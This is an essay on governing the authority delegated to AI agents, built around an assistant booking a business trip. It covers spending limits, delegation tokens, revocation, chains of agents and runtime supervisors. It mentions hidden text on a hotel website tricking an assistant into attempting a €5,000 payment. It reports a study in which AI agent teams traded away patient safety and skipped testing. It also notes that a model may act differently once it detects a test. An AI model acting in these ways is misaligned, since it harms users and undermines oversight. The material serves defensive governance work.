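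The hardest objection to leaving decisions with officials is that a more accurate machine may serve people better. Suppose officials wrongly reject 90 of every 1,000 valid claims for disability benefit, and a program would wrongly reject 40. Leaving the decisions with officials would then deny another 50 disabled people money they are owed. Engin and colleagues accept that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They write that a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes. But they answer that greater accuracy, though it improves what a system does, doesn't settle who is accountable for it.

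That answer is incomplete because a minister can be accountable for a program without taking part in each decision. Having a named official to argue with is of some value to a claimant, but the 50 people who lose their benefit might reasonably prefer the program.

For benefits, a government could get most of both advantages by letting the program approve claims but not reject them. Of the 1,000 valid claims, the program would approve 960 and pass 40 to officials. If the officials approved 30 of those, only 10 valid claims would be rejected. The program would also approve some invalid claims that nobody checked, so the government would have to decide how much money it was willing to lose on them. The same arrangement is much riskier for bail, where a wrong release can lead to somebody's death. It offers little help in child protection, where leaving a child at home and taking the child away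 can both do lasting harm.

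## How can delegated authority be limited while a system is running?

A government that lets a program approve benefit claims but not reject them needs a way to block any rejection the program attempts. Such limits are harder to set for AI agents, which choose their own steps and may pass some of them to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for setting limits on these agents but reports no experiments. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that assign a task; transfer authority, responsibility and accountability; set roles and limits; make the intention clear; and establish trust between the parties.

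Suppose a sales manager in Dublin asks her company's AI assistant to arrange a trip to Milan, where she has to meet a customer at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. Her budget is €1,200, and she needs a hotel without stairs because she has a bad knee. The assistant can read her calendar, search for flights and hotels, send email and pay with a company card.

### Which steps need control?

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, four of which matter most for governance:

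- Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. Missing the meeting could lose the customer, while a room with a poor view hardly matters.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the result. The manager can cancel a refundable room but cannot unsend an email.
- Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. It is easy to confirm that a ticket exists but hard to tell whether it was the best one available.
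- Subjectivity is how far success depends on taste, as with a restaurant for dinner with the customer.

A non-refundable ticket is easy to verify but hard to reverse, so the check has to come before the payment. The restaurant is a matter of taste but easy to cancel, so the assistant can guess and let the manager change it. Applied to the whole trip, the framework might produce limits like these:

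| Step | What the assistant may do | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Alone, for the week of the trip only | The entries it read |
| Compare flights and hotels | Alone | The options it found and its choice |
| Book a refundable room | Alone, up to €180 a night | The price and cancellation deadline |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Only if the manager approves that flight at that price | Her approval and the airline's confirmation |
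| Email the customer to move the meeting | Only if she approves the text | The text and her approval |
| Pass the booking to a second agent | Alone, if the company has approved that agent | What authority it passed on, and until when |

Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, gives companies similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to observing and perhaps auditing afterwards. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, because overseeing everything becomes impractical at scale. It also advises companies to guard against automation bias by monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If the manager approves every ticket within two seconds, she is probably not reading the details.

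### Granting a narrow permission

If the manager just tells the assistant not to spend more than €1,200, the limit depends on how a language model interprets her words. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes such instructions as too unreliable to use alone. It suggests that a model translate the instruction into a machine-readable rule, which the user checks and ordinary software then enforces.

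They would mainly limit which resources an agent can use, such as accounts, websites and money, because these are easier to list than every action that counts as arranging a trip. If hidden text on a hotel's website tricks the assistant into trying to pay €5,000, the card's spending limit blocks the payment. A company could use such a limit to enforce the kind of cap under which a biased delegate does best. But the limit does not prevent bad purchases within it, and the assistant could still spend €1,200 on a ticket to the wrong city.

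Google's Agent Payments Protocol allows a narrower permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes the user signing a mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction. A mandate for one flight at one price would not authorize the purchase of a different flight. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't check the quality of what the agent buys or hold the money back until the job is done.

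The airline also needs to know whose authority the assistant is using. South and colleagues propose three linked digital tokens. The first identifies the manager, and the second identifies the assistant. The third is a delegation token, signed by the manager, that states what the assistant may do and when the permission expires. The airline can check all three before selling the ticket.

Current login systems are bad at limiting delegated authority. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one app access to another, assumes that a person is there to consent and that the permission covers a single step from app to service. Companies that use it unmodified for agents tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token or give it a broad, permanent key. If an agent buys a plane ticket with a manager's token, the airline's records may show that she bought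 it herself.

Official standards are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last longer than its task and how to revoke its keys. Twelve days later NIST launched a broader programme, described in National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions. Until that project finishes, companies have to choose among competing designs.

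### Watching the work and checking the result

The company can monitor the outcome, the process or both. Checking the bookings at the end is enough for a refundable room, but a non-refundable ticket has to be checked before the assistant buys it. The company could also read the assistant's written reasoning, but a confirmation from the airline is better evidence that the assistant has bought a ticket.

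Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent a reputation, meaning a public, verifiable record of its past work. Agents with good records would get larger budgets and fewer checks. But an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs, so Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for particular skills.

Their strictest proposal is "contract-first decomposition", delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the task is too vague, the delegator splits it until each part can be checked. "Arrange my trip" might become a ticket for arrival on Monday, a step-free room within two kilometres of the customer and a total below €1,200. Payment would stay in escrow until the booking passed these checks, and either side could take a dispute to a panel.

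Splitting a task into parts makes it easier to check, and this suits bookings fairly well. But it also creates gaps between the parts that nobody has been told to check, so every part can pass while the trip fails. For instance, the flight may land at 11.40 p.m. when the hotel's reception closes at 11.

### Handing the booking to a second agent

Now suppose the assistant passes the booking to a travel company's agent, which asks a third agent to find the room. The assistant sums up the request as a central hotel for under €180. Every agent follows its instructions, but the third books a room on the fourth floor of a building without a lift.

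*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. Each handover can shorten or distort the request, and the last agent may log in with a credential that identifies the software but not the manager. If each handover preserved a requirement 90% of the time, it would remain after two handovers 81% of the time and after five 59% of the time. Sending her original request along the whole chain would help, but every company involved would then learn about her knee.

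Tomašev and colleagues explain part of the problem with the "zone of indifference", a term from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For an AI agent, safety training and system instructions set the zone, and the agent complies with anything that doesn't clearly break a rule. In a long chain, each agent may then pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and to query it or ask a human. The hotel agent could have asked whether the guest could manage stairs. But if agents ask about everything, people will start approving requests without reading them.

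Authority should shrink at each handover. The assistant has a €1,200 budget and access to the calendar, but the travel company's agent needs only enough authority to buy one ticket and one room, and the hotel agent only enough for the room. *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording who acted for whom, as existing token standards can, does not reduce the authority passed on at each step. These standards also do not restrict combinations of permissions. Reading the calendar and emailing outsiders may each be harmless, but together they let an agent send the manager's appointments to a stranger.

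The company could also limit the length of delegation chains. With the depth limit in *Overlaying Governance*, a value of zero stops the assistant from delegating at all, and a value of one lets it use the travel company's agent but stops that agent from delegating to another.

Accountability can get lost too. Tomašev and colleagues would make liability follow the contracts, so the manager's company would claim against the travel company, which would claim against whoever runs the hotel agent. They write of agents holding each other liable, but the companies behind the agents would have to pay. For long chains they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which a party must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. Organisers of package holidays in the EU already have similar liability for the hotels they include.

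The assistant may be unable to watch the hotel agent directly. In that case, the travel company's agent would check the hotel agent's work and sign a report, and the assistant would judge how well the travel company's agent checks. This fails if any agent in the chain is unreliable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, cites a formal proof that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it.

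### Withdrawing authority

On Friday the customer cancels the meeting, and the manager withdraws her permission. This can stop further purchases but doesn't undo earlier ones. Agents further down the chain may keep acting until the withdrawal reaches them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) calls this period the "zombie window". One existing design limits it by making each agent regularly obtain proof that the agent above it is still active. If three agents each checked only the one above them, once a minute, a withdrawal could take up to three minutes to reach the last. More frequent checks shorten the window but make a brief network failure more likely to interrupt legitimate work.

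If the hotel agent also works for the company's events team, shutting it down would cancel the authority it received from the events team as well as from the manager. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the link between two agents instead of the agent itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes this method as keeping a shared agent accessible as long as at least one independent chain of authority is valid.

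Tomašev and colleagues also propose that software cancel permissions throughout a chain if an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. That could stop a fraud within seconds. But a false alarm between the flight out and the flight home could leave the manager stuck in Milan, so an automatic cancellation should also alert a person who can finish the task.

Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that for delegation to be legitimate, users must be able to choose what they delegate and revoke it later. Accepting a platform's general terms is not enough. Mateescu also requires limits on scope, oversight that users can follow, ways to contest what the agent did, and the preservation of people's practical abilities. Those abilities matter for revocation because the manager's right to cancel the assistant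 is less useful if she no longer knows how to book a trip herself.

### When a team of agents shares the work

Even with narrow permissions and good records, there may be no agent that checks the whole trip. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure by giving the same software tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders.

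One task was to build a program that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which made the lowest possible average cost

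$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams generally chose less safety than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

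Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. On that task, neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor having coders report concerns to the project manager was enough.

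The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the single agent's level. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap. Appointing a safety lead without the specification helped less consistently.

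Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high because the model that classified the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The success of the safety lead is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team's organisation and observed the result. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so other developers' models may behave differently.

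The study suggests making one agent the lead, responsible for the whole trip, so that it notices the late flight and the closed reception. This conflicts with giving each agent as little authority as possible, because the lead in the study could change anything. The company could compromise by letting the lead see and cancel any booking but not spend money. Nobody knows yet whether a lead with these limits would work as well.

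### Oversight at running speed

In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) argues that oversight should operate while a system is running. Lawmakers and companies mostly write rules before a system runs and assign blame after it does harm. That worked when people could keep pace with what they governed, but agents can make thousands of decisions before anyone reviews one. Rohde draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, which holds that a controller must observe and respond in time.

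Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", a separate system that continuously monitors an AI system's decisions, detects when they drift from the expected pattern and lets people intervene. It would not approve each decision. The idea is untested, but drift is a good reason to want something like it. Suppose the assistant books slightly more expensive hotels each month because nobody objects. No single booking breaks the €180 limit, so the limit doesn't catch the trend, but a system that compares bookings over a year could.

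Rules written in advance can govern fast systems. A card limit, for example, blocks a payment in a fraction of a second. Rohde goes too far in denying this, though Rohde does accept that such rules remain necessary. Warning a person is of little use if the agent keeps going while she reads the message, so the Twin would have to be able to pause the agent. Many tasks don't need machine speed. A ticket purchase can usually wait an hour for the manager's approval, though the fare may rise in the meantime.

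A more basic objection is that somebody still has to trust the automated supervisor. Tomašev and colleagues face the same problem when the assistant depends on the travel company's agent to check the hotel agent. They suggest that a third party certify the checking, but then everyone has to trust the certifier.

The objection is correct, but moving the question can still make it easier to answer. Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake on one trip in 100, and a supervisor catches 90% of these mistakes. Serious mistakes then get through on only one trip in 1,000. If the supervisor runs on the same model and misses many of the same things, it might catch only half, which leaves one in 200. The company can estimate the share caught by planting faulty bookings, much as airports test their screeners, though a model that detects the test may behave differently in normal use.

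A supervisor can also be much simpler than the agent it watches. Anyone who can read a few lines of code can check a program that compares a ticket's price with the amount the manager approved. A supervisor also needs less authority. If it can only pause payments, it can't spend the manager's money, and its worst mistakes are letting a bad booking through or holding up a good one.
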